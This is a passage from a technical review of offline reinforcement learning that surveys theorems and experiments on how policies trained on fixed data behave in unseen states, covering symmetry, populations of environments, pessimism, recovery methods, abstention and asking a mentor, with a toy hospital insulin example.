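| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Heavy symmetric pessimism helped here, probably because in these targets $\eta$ also sets the margin between the best action and the rest, and a wider margin helps meet the first theorem's condition. The asymmetric targets kept a margin of about 0.01 for most actions, so comparing 0.99 with 0.68 mixes the effects of the margin and the broken symmetry. Comparing 0.68 with the shared starting point of 0.76 is cleaner, and shows a drop of 0.08 from the asymmetry when $\eta$ is 1. In the last row the network failed in the training contexts too, so its poor test result is only partly a failure to generalise.

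In a further experiment, they ran two complete offline algorithms, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, on ten recorded episodes from a single shoulder position. Implicit Q-learning avoids estimating values for unrecorded actions. The episodes came from an expert policy, from a policy that acted at random 60 per cent of the time, or half from each. Because the 90-degree symmetry was known, the researchers could also train on rotated copies of the recorded readings, or train on the original readings with a consistency term that penalises the network when its outputs for a reading and its rotated copy differ. The returns below are averages over 20 runs, each tested at 100 random angles.

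| Algorithm | Data | Original data only | Rotated copies as data | Consistency term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Implicit Q-learning | Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Implicit Q-learning | Partly random | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Conservative Q-learning | Expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Conservative Q-learning | Mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Conservative Q-learning | Partly random | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

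Without rotated copies, five of the six policies scored a perfect 1.0 at the recorded shoulder position and the sixth scored 0.75, but these scores didn't predict their test returns of a third to a half. The consistency term gave the best average or tied for it in every row. Its advantage was largest for implicit Q-learning on imperfect data, where training on rotated copies also teaches the network to repeat the recorded mistakes at four angles. Implicit Q-learning estimates values with a separate network, and making only that network symmetric didn't help because the policy doesn't use it when it runs.

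These results cover only unseen states that a symmetry maps onto states the optimal policy visits in training. The theorem would not cover an arm with a longer forearm or a state that the optimal policy never enters at any angle.

Records from four shoulder positions can test the 90-degree symmetry, because each action's average results should match across the four. They cannot test the angles in between, where there might be an obstacle. The offline experiments used records from one position, so even the 90-degree symmetry came from the researchers' knowledge of the arm. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be limited to systems whose symmetries people know beforehand.

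### Environments drawn from a population

A hospital group might have records from many wards and want a policy for a ward that is about to open. In *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) assume that old and new wards are independent draws from the same population, without requiring a feature or symmetry that links the new ward to any particular old one. The policy is a single rule that depends on the patient's state but not on the ward. Its loss is its average shortfall, over the whole population, against the best such rule. This aim is weaker than the worst-case protection of a robust MDP, and it does not include finding the best policy for each ward.

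Pooling all the records into one dataset can fail badly. Wang and colleagues give an example with one state, one decision, three actions and two equally common environments, here wards V and W.

| Action | Reward in V | Reward in W | Who took it | Average in the pooled record | Average over both wards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | V, nearly always | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | V, rarely | 0 | 0.5 |
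| 3 | −1 | 1 | W, always | 1 | 0 |

Each ward mostly did what worked there, so the pooled record makes actions 1 and 3 look perfect, however large it is. A learner that chooses either one earns 0 on average, while action 2 would earn 0.5.

In general, a pooled record without ward labels is indistinguishable from one collected in an "average MDP". Its expected reward is

$$\bar r_h(s,a)=\frac{\mathbb E_c\big[\mu_{c,h}(s,a)\,r_{c,h}(s,a)\big]}{\mathbb E_c\big[\mu_{c,h}(s,a)\big]}$$

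where $\mu_{c,h}(s,a)$ is how often the data from environment $c$ contain the pair at step $h$. The transition probabilities follow the same weighting. The pooled data satisfy the compliance condition of Jin and colleagues for this average MDP, so their theorem holds in full. It bounds the loss in an environment that is not any of the real wards.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why copying the recorded actions sometimes generalises better than offline reinforcement learning. Their example does not show that advantage, however, because a policy that copies the pooled record almost always takes action 1 or 3, which also earns close to 0.

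Their remedy, pessimistic empirical risk minimisation, computes a pessimistic value for each candidate policy in each ward from that ward's records alone, then picks the policy with the highest average. If both wards had also tried action 2 on one patient in ten, its pooled average would be 0.5, still below the 1 that actions 1 and 3 each get. With the wards kept apart and ample records, action 2 scores 0 in V and 1 in W, so it still averages 0.5. Action 1 scores 1 in V, but W has no records of it, so it gets the lowest possible reward there, −1, and averages 0. Action 3 also averages 0, because it scores 1 in W and has no records in V, so the method picks action 2.

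In the original example, ward labels alone would not have been enough. W has no data on action 2, so the method would score that action −1 there and −0.5 on average, then pick action 1 or 3, as the pooled learner did.

### The price of a new environment

The theorem for this method has a term for each of the two difficulties. With $n$ environments, the loss is at most, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

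$$7\sqrt{\frac{2\log(6\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}}+\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{i,\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_{i,h}(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The first term comes from having seen only a sample of wards, and is the same kind of error that ordinary supervised learning has with a finite sample. The second term is the pessimism bound from the single-environment theory, averaged over the recorded wards. More episodes per ward shrink the second term but not the first, which depends on the number of wards.

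The number $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the policy class by counting how many policies are needed for every policy in the class to be very close to one of them. If the class contains every possible policy, $\log\mathcal N$ is roughly the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps, times a logarithmic factor. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 28 steps, and ignoring constants in $\log\mathcal N$, the first term drops below 28, the largest possible loss, only after about 670,000 wards. At $\delta = 0.05$, if the group instead chooses among 1,000 candidate policies, the term is about 3.4 with 100 wards and about 1.1 with 1,000 wards.

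A second algorithm, pessimistic proximal policy optimisation, avoids the dependence on $\mathcal N$. It visits the wards in turn, each time shifting the policy towards actions with higher pessimistic estimates in the previous ward, and then returns one of the $n$ intermediate policies at random. The first term of its bound is $10\sqrt{H^2\log A/n}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. In the same example, this term falls below 28 after about 230 wards, but reducing it to 1 would take about 180,000. The guarantee holds with a probability of only two thirds. Wang and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm could have the advantages of both.

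Wang and colleagues also combine the two kinds of assumption by modeling every ward as a linear MDP with the same $\phi$ but its own $\mu$ and $\theta$. The features then allow generalization between patients within a ward, and the random draw allows it between wards. If the data in each ward contain every feature direction often enough, the loss falls as $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of episodes per ward.

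Wang (2025) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision Making*, that these methods clearly outperformed earlier offline algorithms on Procgen, a set of video games with procedurally generated levels.

### What a random draw leaves uncovered

The theorem requires every environment to start in the same state, so it doesn't cover a patient who arrives in some other condition. One could add an artificial first state from which each ward receives its own mix of patients. A new ward might then begin with patients whom nobody recorded. The theorem would cover that ward on average over the population, but one could conclude little from that about any particular patient.

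The theorem also doesn't determine how to act in an unseen state. If the policy class contains every rule and the method treats each state separately, the average score doesn't depend on what a policy does in a state that no ward recorded, so all actions tie there, as they did for a single environment. The guarantee still holds because such states are rare in new wards when $n$ is large, but the bound loosens as the number of states grows, since that number enters $\log\mathcal N$. A small policy class does determine the action, because a rule that does well in the recorded states also specifies what to do in the others. Whether that action is right depends on the class, as it did with features.

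Coverage must also hold separately in each ward, because the penalties in the second term are evaluated along the comparator's path through ward $i$ and depend only on that ward's records. If half of the wards never tried the action that is best overall, the records of the other half cannot make up for it, and the bound stays large.

A hospital group can partly test the assumption that new wards come from the same population as the wards in its data. It can set aside some wards, train on the rest and estimate how well the policy would have done in the wards it set aside. This requires records of staff in those wards taking the actions the policy would choose. A good result is evidence about wards like those in the data, but it cannot show that the next ward comes from the same population. For example, a group that has only run adult wards has no data from a ward resembling a children's ward.

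## Is there any theory of how to act in an unseen state?

Some methods use features, similarity or symmetry to extend estimates from recorded states to unseen ones. Others start from an agent that has already reached an unseen state. Some of these lower the estimated values of such states, some train the policy to return to recorded states, and others let the agent ask for help or keep learning after deployment.

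### Low values for unseen states

Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimates of unrecorded actions at recorded states. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, extend the idea to unseen states with an algorithm called PessORL. It chooses the function $Q$ that minimises

$$\varepsilon\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\phi},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\beta},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\alpha\,\mathcal C(Q)+\text{Bellman error}$$

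Here $d^\beta$ is the distribution of states in the data, and $d^\phi$ favours states far from the data. The first part lowers values under $d^\phi$ and raises them under $d^\beta$. $\mathcal C$ is the penalty from conservative Q-learning, and the Bellman error measures how badly $Q$ fits the recorded transitions. The algorithm finds unseen states by training several dynamics models and looking for states where their predictions disagree.

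The main theorem is that the learned value of every state is at most its true value. It assumes that the learner has the exact rewards and transition probabilities, but a learner with those could compute the best action everywhere. The theorem also requires $\varepsilon/\alpha$ to stay within a bound proportional to $d^\beta(s)$ at the least covered state. If any state with positive probability under $d^\phi$ has zero probability in the data, the bound is zero and the theorem allows no penalty.

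A sharper condition could probably avoid this, because the penalty can only lower the estimate at an unseen state. But no recorded transition starts there, so no Bellman error limits how far the estimate can fall. If the learner treats each state separately, the minimum is minus infinity, which is a correct lower bound on any value. When rewards and transitions are estimated, Li, Tang and colleagues claim the bound only for states and actions in the data, and say the error elsewhere cannot be bounded. A further theorem shows that a large enough $\varepsilon$ makes the average value lower under $d^\phi$ than under $d^\beta$. In their benchmark tests, PessORL did better than methods that handle only unseen actions.

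Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the state value $V$ directly. When the learner treats each state separately, each round of training gives

$$V_{\text{new}}(s)=\big(\widehat{\mathbb B}^{\pi}V_{\text{old}}\big)(s)+\alpha-\alpha\,\frac{d(s)}{d^{\beta}(s)}$$

where $\widehat{\mathbb B}^{\pi}$ is the backup estimated from the data for the current policy, and $d$ is a distribution of states that the user chooses.

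In the toy ward with the bolder dose, 1.8 per cent of the records show low glucose and 88.2 per cent show glucose in range. If $d$ gives these two states 10 and 80 per cent, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, each round lowers the value of low glucose by 0.46 and raises the value of glucose in range by 0.01.

If $\alpha$ is large enough, the estimate averaged over $d$ is at most the true average, though the estimates of some states can still be too high. The theorem also requires $d$ to stay within the states that the data distribution covers, since otherwise the formula divides by zero. The "out-of-distribution" states in this theorem are therefore states that are rare in the data, and the theorem does not apply to states absent from the data.

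The practical algorithm also lowers values at some states outside the data. From a recorded state, it takes an action from the current policy, uses a learned model to predict the next state, and lowers the value there. These predicted states are one step from recorded ones, and the theorem does not cover those that fall outside the data.

### Why a lower bound does not choose an action

Even a lower bound that held at every unseen state would not determine which action to take there. The environments $M_a$ and $M_b$ from earlier differ only in which action is right at the unseen state $x$, and the wrong action earns 0. A method that computes its bounds from the data gives the same bounds in both environments. Each action is wrong in one of them, so its bound must be 0 or less. The method could give one action a bound of 0 and the other −1, but nothing in the data would justify the difference.

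PessORL's penalty tends to remove differences between actions. It lowers each action's value at $x$ in proportion to how often the current policy takes that action, so the preferred action's value falls fastest. When it drops below the next action's value, the policy switches, and that action's value starts to fall. The action the policy ends up preferring therefore depends partly on when training stops.

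A low value at $x$ might still steer the policy away before the agent reaches $x$. But the ordinary training targets use only next states in the data, so the value at $x$ never enters them if the learner treats states separately. With a neural network, lowering the value at $x$ also lowers the values of similar inputs, which can discourage actions that lead towards $x$. The method of Chen, Yan and colleagues also uses predicted next states when it updates the policy, so a low value at one of those states can affect the choice of action at recorded states.

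Once an agent is in an unseen state $x$, it would need to know where each action leads. It may correctly learn from the values of recorded states that it should return to them, but $Q(x,a)$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and the data contain no next states for $x$.

### Training the policy to return

*Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) presents out-of-sample state recovery (OSR), a method that teaches a policy to return to familiar states by using unseen states constructed from recorded ones. OSR has three steps.

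1. Take a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, and add a little random noise to $s$ to get a state $\hat s$. Keep $a$ and $s'$ as they are.
2. Train an inverse dynamics model on the original and noisy transitions together. Given a state and a next state, it predicts the action that connects them.
3. Train the policy at $\hat s$ to match the model's answer for the pair $\hat s$ and $s'$, alongside ordinary conservative Q-learning.

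How well this works depends on how varied the recorded actions are. Suppose each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 1, and a recorded patient at 10 got 2 units and went to 8. The noisy copy of this patient is at 10.5. If everyone near 10 got 2 units, the data contain no other dose to learn from, so the model gives 2 units here too. The patient goes to 8.5, still 0.5 away from the recorded path. If the staff gave a variety of doses, the model can learn how the dose relates to the drop in glucose, and it will suggest nearly 2.5 units, which brings the patient close to 8.

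The main theorem states that this training gives the same policy as directly matching the next states from $\hat s$ to those that followed $s$ in the data. One assumption is that nearby states have similar next states under the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$. The proof uses a strong form of this assumption, in which the ratio of any next state's probabilities from two nearby states lies between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$.

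That assumption also determines what the policy learns. By the definition of the inverse model, the target probability of action $a$ at $\hat s$ is

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid\hat s)\,\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid\hat s,a)\,\frac{P(s'\mid s,\pi_\beta)}{P(s'\mid\hat s,\pi_\beta)}$$

The sum is an average of ratios that all lie within $\delta$ of 1, so the target is $\pi_\beta(a\mid\hat s)$ to within a factor of $1\pm\delta$. The policy therefore learns to do what the staff would have done at $\hat s$. If they never encountered $\hat s$, the data don't include their action there, and the inverse model has to extrapolate it from nearby states.

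The theorem also assumes that the behaviour policy can reach every state from every other state in one step, so every state is in the support of the data and can be missing only by chance. The theorem does not bound the reward lost from an unseen state, and neither does a similar theorem for a variant that changes the values instead of the policy.

The experiments are more encouraging. Jiang and colleagues trained policies on a mix of mediocre and expert data from simulated robots, then disturbed the robots during testing with bursts of random actions. The table shows scores with no disturbance and with the longest burst, 20 steps, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

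| Robot | Conservative Q-learning, undisturbed | Conservative Q-learning, disturbed | OSR, undisturbed | OSR, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 62.4 | 42.1 | 94.7 | 91.7 |
| Two-legged walker | 98.7 | 52.0 | 114.3 | 110.1 |
| One-legged hopper | 111.0 | 54.4 | 113.1 | 106.1 |

The conservative policy lost up to half of its score, while OSR lost at most 6 per cent. State deviation correction, an older recovery method that predicts next states with a forward model, lost up to 21 per cent. These are good results for small departures from the data, where the states before and after a push resemble each other.

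### Returning to better states

Going back to the data is a poor aim if much of the data is bad. A patient who is slightly off the recorded path should not return to a recorded state in which patients usually did badly. The method in Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, called SCAS, therefore prefers recorded next states with high values. Let $N(s'\mid s)$ be how often $s'$ follows $s$ in the data. SCAS aims for

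$$N^*(s'\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\alpha V(s'))\,N(s'\mid s)}{\sum_{s''}\exp(\alpha V(s''))\,N(s''\mid s)}$$

Suppose half of the recorded patients in some state $s$ went to a next state worth 0.9 and half to one worth 0.4. With $\alpha$ at 5, the setting that generally worked best, the target gives 92 per cent of the weight to the better state and none to any next state that never followed $s$ in the data.

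SCAS then adds noise to $s$, as OSR does, and trains the policy to pick an action at $\hat s$ that leads to these preferred next states. A learned model of the dynamics, $M$, predicts where each action leads. The policy is trained to increase

$$\mathbb E_{(s,s')\sim\mathcal D}\;\mathbb E_{\hat s}\left[\frac{\exp(\alpha V(s'))}{\exp(\alpha V(s))}\,\log M\big(s'\mid\hat s,\pi(\hat s)\big)\right]$$

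The two formal results about SCAS concern unseen actions. They show that when the noise in its objective is set to zero, the best policy takes only recorded actions at recorded states, whether the dynamics are deterministic or random. Mao and colleagues support the recovery from unseen states only with experiments.

In the most direct test, a simulated point robot must reach a goal on a rectangular map. The researchers deleted every transition that touched one quarter of the map, then started the robot at random places in that quarter. SCAS left the quarter after 23 steps on average and scored 572. Implicit Q-learning, which does no recovery training, took 38 steps and scored 335, with much more variation between training runs.

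The noise that SCAS adds in training is tiny compared with that gap. The best standard deviations were 0.001 and 0.01, while the deleted region was 1.5 units wide and 2.5 long. Performance fell sharply at a noise level of 1. Most of the success in the deleted quarter must therefore come from the networks' extrapolation. Extrapolating was probably easy here, since a push is likely to move the robot much the same way everywhere on a plain map. But a model of adult patients could be very inaccurate for the six-year-old, and the policy would then learn a "recovery" that works only in the model.

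Mao and colleagues also varied the quality of the model by stopping its training early. SCAS improved as the model's training loss fell, then levelled off at a high score. But training loss measures how well the model fits recorded transitions, so it can be low even when the model is wrong just outside the data, where recovery depends on its predictions.

On 12 standard robot datasets, SCAS scored 810 in total, against 715 for state deviation correction and 607 for OSR. SCAS used one set of settings throughout, while the other two were tuned. OSR's results are better in its own paper, where Jiang and colleagues report 97 on a hopper dataset on which OSR scored 42 in this comparison. Much of SCAS's total may not come from recovery, because the same objective also suppresses actions that are not in the data.

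*RAD* (2025) guides the agent toward promising target states retrieved from the dataset, instead of relying on small noise. In maze experiments, the dataset excluded every recorded run that entered the bottom-right region, and the agent started there. RAD was more robust than the methods it was compared with. This evidence is again experimental, and getting from the unseen region to the target still depends on extrapolation.

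### Saying "I don't know"

An agent that recognizes an unfamiliar state could refuse to act. In "knows what it knows" learning, which researchers developed for reinforcement learning, the learner may abstain, but every prediction it makes must be correct. The aim is to abstain as rarely as possible. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes this as the case where a wrong prediction carries an infinite penalty and abstaining carries a finite one. In place of coverage, the framework assumes that the true function belongs to a known class and that the learner is shown the correct answer after abstaining.

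*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) shows how long a learner may have to abstain if it must never be wrong. In its example, there are $n$ yes-or-no features, and exactly one combination of them has a positive label. An ordinary learner can predict "negative" every time and make one mistake, but a learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain until it has seen $2^n-1$ examples, which is 1,048,575 with 20 features. In the ward, the rare combination might be a patient for whom the usual dose is fatal. Abstaining would be justified for that patient, but the learner could also give no recommendation for the million patients before them. Later versions of the requirement allow a fixed number of mistakes.

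### Asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and act on the answer. At each of $T$ time steps, the agent's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, but the agent never observes these probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The goal is for both the regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks to go to zero as $T$ grows.

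Their main assumption is local generalisation. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action $y$ in situation $x$, then

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Under this assumption, copying what the mentor would do in a similar situation is nearly as safe as asking about the present one. The similar assumption about body weight in the last section limited the loss for a single decision, but this kind of assumption is not enough over many decisions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the share of decisions on which an algorithm asks the mentor goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

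The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is right, independently of the other sections, so an answer in one reveals nothing about the rest. Suppose there are a million decisions, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and $L$ is 1. At least 90 per cent of the sections never get an answer, and the agent guesses wrongly in about half of those, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake adds only about 1/40,000 to the risk on average, because local generalisation limits how dangerous a small section can be. With that many mistakes, the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

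A second assumption rules out this example. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn, meaning roughly that the class cannot produce every pattern of right and wrong actions across many sections. A fairly simple algorithm then works. It learns to predict the mentor's actions and occasionally asks the mentor at random to improve its predictions. It also asks whenever the nearest situation in which the mentor gave the predicted action is too far from the current one.

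Learning limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits how much each one adds to the risk. Suppose weight is the only relevant feature, $L$ is 0.001 per kilogram, and the agent asks when the nearest example is more than 2 kilograms away. Each mistake then adds at most 0.002 to the risk, so ten mistakes add at most 0.02. The algorithm needs only the distance to the nearest example, not the value of $L$.

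Both assumptions are necessary. Without local generalisation, a single wrong action could make catastrophe certain, and the agent cannot avoid every mistake even with a simple policy class.

### Irreversible decisions

The 2024 result covers only safety, and its inputs do not come from an MDP. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to reward in MDPs where some actions are irreversible and the agent is never reset. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and another leads to low reward forever. An agent that learns only by trying actions cannot tell them apart in time, for the same reason that no offline algorithm can tell $M_a$ from $M_b$.

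There is a proof that an agent with a mentor can make its average regret per step go to zero, along with the share of steps on which it asks the mentor a question. Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state. The state space may be infinite, so the agent may never see the same state twice.

The algorithm never observes payoffs, so its safety guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The proof uses this to get from safety to reward, since these functions can be constructed afterwards from the MDP's transition probabilities.

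The number of questions depends heavily on the number of features $n$. For the safety problem, the 2025 bound grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, down from $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ in the 2024 paper. The table leaves out constants.

| Features | Questions in a million decisions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 178,000 |
| 10 | 534,000 |
| 140, as in the insulin records | 952,000 |

The last row means asking nearly every time. An encoding with a few relevant features would help, but someone has to find one in which nearby patients respond alike.

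Asking a mentor when a state is unfamiliar is the closest thing so far to a theory of how to act outside the data. A rule based on distance from the data would treat the six-year-old as unfamiliar and ask, rather than extrapolate from adults as a straight line through their ages would. But the mentor must be available at every step, answer before the agent acts, and know what to do for the child. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so if the mentor treats children badly, the agent may do so too.

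The theorem also assumes the agent starts without data. If the mentor is the staff whose decisions the hospital recorded, each record looks like a question they have already answered, so starting with the records should reduce the number of new questions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues leave the use of an offline dataset to future work.

Robotics researchers have tested a similar idea without a guarantee. *RECALL* (2026) collects corrective demonstrations when a robot's policy becomes highly uncertain, then trains on them together with the earlier data. Demonstrations that started only from the first uncertain state led to 72.4 per cent success, against 68.4 per cent for a larger set that started from every uncertain state. One explanation is that the first uncertain state marks where the robot begins to go wrong, so a demonstration from there covers the rest of the task. The method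 depends on the uncertainty rising in time, but a network's estimate may stay low in an unfamiliar state.

### Learning after deployment

An agent without a mentor may still learn from the results of its own actions. Ni and colleagues argue that if a policy will keep improving after deployment, offline training should prepare it to do so. Such a policy needs to remember what has happened since deployment, try uncertain actions, and correct itself when they fail.

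A policy that remembers past rewards can do better in an unseen state than a fixed policy. Suppose we change the example with $M_a$ and $M_b$ so that the patient stays in the unseen state $x$ for 28 decisions, and at each one the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Any fixed policy still loses at least 14 on average in one of the two environments. A policy that tries $a$ and switches if it gets no reward loses at most 1, because the first reward reveals which environment is real, which no amount of offline training could do.

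Ni and colleagues suggest a Bayesian version of this. The learner starts with a prior probability for each possible environment $M$ and updates it with the dataset $\mathcal D$. It then looks for the policy with the highest average return over the environments that remain plausible. After deployment, the history $h_t$ changes the probabilities again:

$$\Pr(M\mid\mathcal D,h_t)\;\propto\;\Pr(M\mid\mathcal D)\,\Pr(h_t\mid M,\mathcal D)$$

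The dataset has the same probability in $M_a$ and $M_b$, so it does not change their relative odds. In an unseen state, the prior replaces data coverage as the basis for choosing an action. If the prior gives $M_a$ a probability of 0.9, the best fixed policy takes $a$ and has an average loss of 2.8 under that prior, while the policy that can switch has an average loss of 0.1. If the prior gives the real environment zero probability, no later evidence can raise it. Exact calculation is usually intractable, so researchers often train several models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, but models trained on the same records can agree on a wrong prediction.

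Adaptation also requires that the agent can notice and reverse its mistakes. If the first action at $x$ decides everything that follows, as in "Heaven or Hell", switching actions later does not help, and the worst-case loss is again at least 14. In a hospital, adapting would mean experimenting on the first patient in an unseen state, which offline learning was supposed to avoid. Ni and colleagues reply that an adaptive policy can still be risk-averse and that some conservatism may remain necessary. They also acknowledge that overestimated values become a problem again once that conservatism is relaxed.

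Some researchers describe the theory as largely open. Existing guarantees assume that the data cover good actions, and they usually apply to policies that look only at the current state. No general result establishes which datasets favour an adaptive policy, or when remembering recent events is enough and when the policy itself needs further training.

Guarantees exist for the narrower case where an algorithm learns from old data and then continues training by trial and error. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) proves one for an environment that may have changed since the data were collected, assuming that the dynamics are a weighted mixture of known models with unknown weights. How much the old data help depends on the size of the change relative to the data's coverage. In the paper's simulations, a learner that ignored the change did worse at first when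 it had more old data, because it was more confident in the wrong model. The guarantee limits the total loss over all the new episodes, so it allows large losses for the first patients if later ones do well enough.

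## How do offline-trained policies behave from unseen states in experiments?

In a simulator, researchers can start a trained policy in any state and measure its reward, even if no theorem covers that state. Several groups have trained policies on fixed datasets and then started them in states unlike any in the data, or in states that appear there only rarely. Nearly all of these experiments measure only reward, which can rise because a policy extrapolated well or because it acted carefully.

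### New levels of familiar games

Most early benchmarks trained and tested a policy in the same environment. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) instead trained on 200 levels of each of 16 Procgen video games, tuned their methods on 50 other levels, and tested on levels outside both groups. Levels of the same game differ in layout and dynamics but share the same rules for reward. They compared behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, with two transformer-based methods and three offline reinforcement learning algorithms, including conservative and implicit Q-learning.

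Behaviour cloning scored highest on both the training levels and the new ones, whether an expert had produced all the data or half of it came from a policy half as good. Every offline method scored below PPO, a standard algorithm that learned by trial and error.

However, the offline reinforcement learning algorithms already trailed cloning on the training levels. With the mixed data, all the methods lost about the same amount between training levels and new ones. The main weakness of the offline reinforcement learning algorithms was therefore in learning from many levels at once. A control experiment by Mediratta and colleagues supports this reading. When they trained and tested on a single level with mixed data, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning in most games.

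Adding training levels improved scores on new levels much more than adding data did. With the dataset fixed at a million transitions, scores rose as the number of training levels grew from 200 to 100,000. With 200 levels, ten times as many transitions raised scores only slightly. The theorem for environments drawn from a population partly fits this pattern. Its first term shrinks by a factor of about 22 as the number of environments grows from 200 to 100,000, and it does not depend on the amount of data per environment.

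But its second term, the penalties within each environment, should have grown. At 100,000 levels the dataset averages only ten transitions per level, far too few for a useful penalty. The networks must have used what the levels have in common, which the theorem doesn't account for unless someone supplies shared features. Mediratta and colleagues also trained a new expert for each number of levels, which changed the data in another way.

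The experiments also included WebShop, a simulated shopping site where an agent has to find and buy a described product. On the training instructions, the BCQ algorithm bought exactly the right product slightly more often than cloning did, but its average score, which gives partial credit for near matches, was lower. The researchers interpret this as BCQ clicking "buy" only when it was confident. On new instructions, cloning had both a higher success rate and a higher score.

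In one newer study, offline reinforcement learning generally did better than imitation on new tasks. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of agents in four simulated settings, including a warehouse where robots fetch shelves, and tested them on tasks with different layouts, sizes or numbers of agents. All three algorithms used the same network, and the two that learned values generally outperformed the one that only imitated, especially on data of mixed quality.

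Training on several tasks instead of one multiplied the average return on new tasks by 5.4 in the warehouse and by 1.3 in a food-gathering game, with an average of 3.2 over the four settings. These are the largest gains across different numbers of training tasks, so they are somewhat generous. In the food-gathering game, the conservative algorithm got worse as tasks were added, which Hidaoui and colleagues attribute to data mostly from near-perfect play. As in Procgen, extra transitions from the same tasks raised scores on those tasks but barely changed scores on new ones.

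The new levels and tasks contain states that are missing from the data, but they share a generator or a set of rules with the recorded ones. Good results on them are evidence about levels and tasks related in this way, not about arbitrary unseen states.

### Does the value function fail, or the policy?

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) investigated why offline policies fail even when they start where the recorded episodes did. They studied methods that first learn a value function and then derive a policy from it, which let them change one step while keeping the other fixed.

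How a policy was derived from the value function often mattered more than how the value function was learned. For a simulated walker trained on exploratory data, a policy that copied recorded actions, with more weight on those of high value, scored 99. A policy that moved its actions towards higher values while staying close to the data scored 191 with the same type of value function. Over 16 combinations of task and value-learning method, the second way of deriving a policy did at least as well as the first in 15.

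They then measured how far each policy's actions were from those of an expert, on three sets of states: the training data, held-out data of the same kind, and the states the policy itself visited when it ran. The last measure is

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim p^{\pi}}\big[(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^2\big]$$

where $p^\pi$ is the distribution of states that the policy visits and $\pi^*$ is the expert. On six tasks, they let policies trained offline continue learning by trial and error. In many of the tasks, the error on the policy's own states fell while the errors on training and held-out data stayed flat. The error on the policy's own states was also the best predictor of performance.

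This fits the distinction between unseen actions and unseen states. The algorithms had largely learned what to do in states the data covered, and further gains came from states the policy reached by itself. However, the experiment doesn't distinguish states missing from the data from those that were only rare. Park and colleagues note that no method can guarantee good behaviour in such states without better coverage or assumptions about structure.

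Where the researcher can choose the data, they recommend coverage over quality. They added noise to an expert's actions, which made the recorded actions worse but spread them over more states, and performance generally improved. When the data are fixed, they adjust each action as the policy runs:

$$a\leftarrow a+\beta\,\nabla_aQ(s,a)$$

This moves the action a small step in the direction that raises the learned value fastest. It improved scores on many of the eight tasks, so the value function must often have contained useful information at those states that the policy had not learned.

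The adjustment is the opposite of pessimism because it relies on the value estimate even in unfamiliar states. In the earlier insulin example, a network estimated the value of a dose increase at 9 when its true value was 2. A step towards higher estimated values there would make the dose worse.

### Starting in a deleted part of a maze

The clearest way to test a policy from unseen states is to remove a region from the data and start the policy inside it. *RAD* does this in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must walk to a goal and is rewarded only on arrival. A second version keeps 20 per cent of the region's data, so its states are rare instead of unseen.

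RAD finds recorded states near the robot, picks a target on a successful run that passes through them, and plans a path to it. The version in the table plans with DiffuserLite, which the researchers also tested alone. The numbers are success rates in per cent.

| Maze | Data and start | Conservative Q-learning | DiffuserLite | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | All data, usual start | 65.8 | 78.0 | 86.7 |
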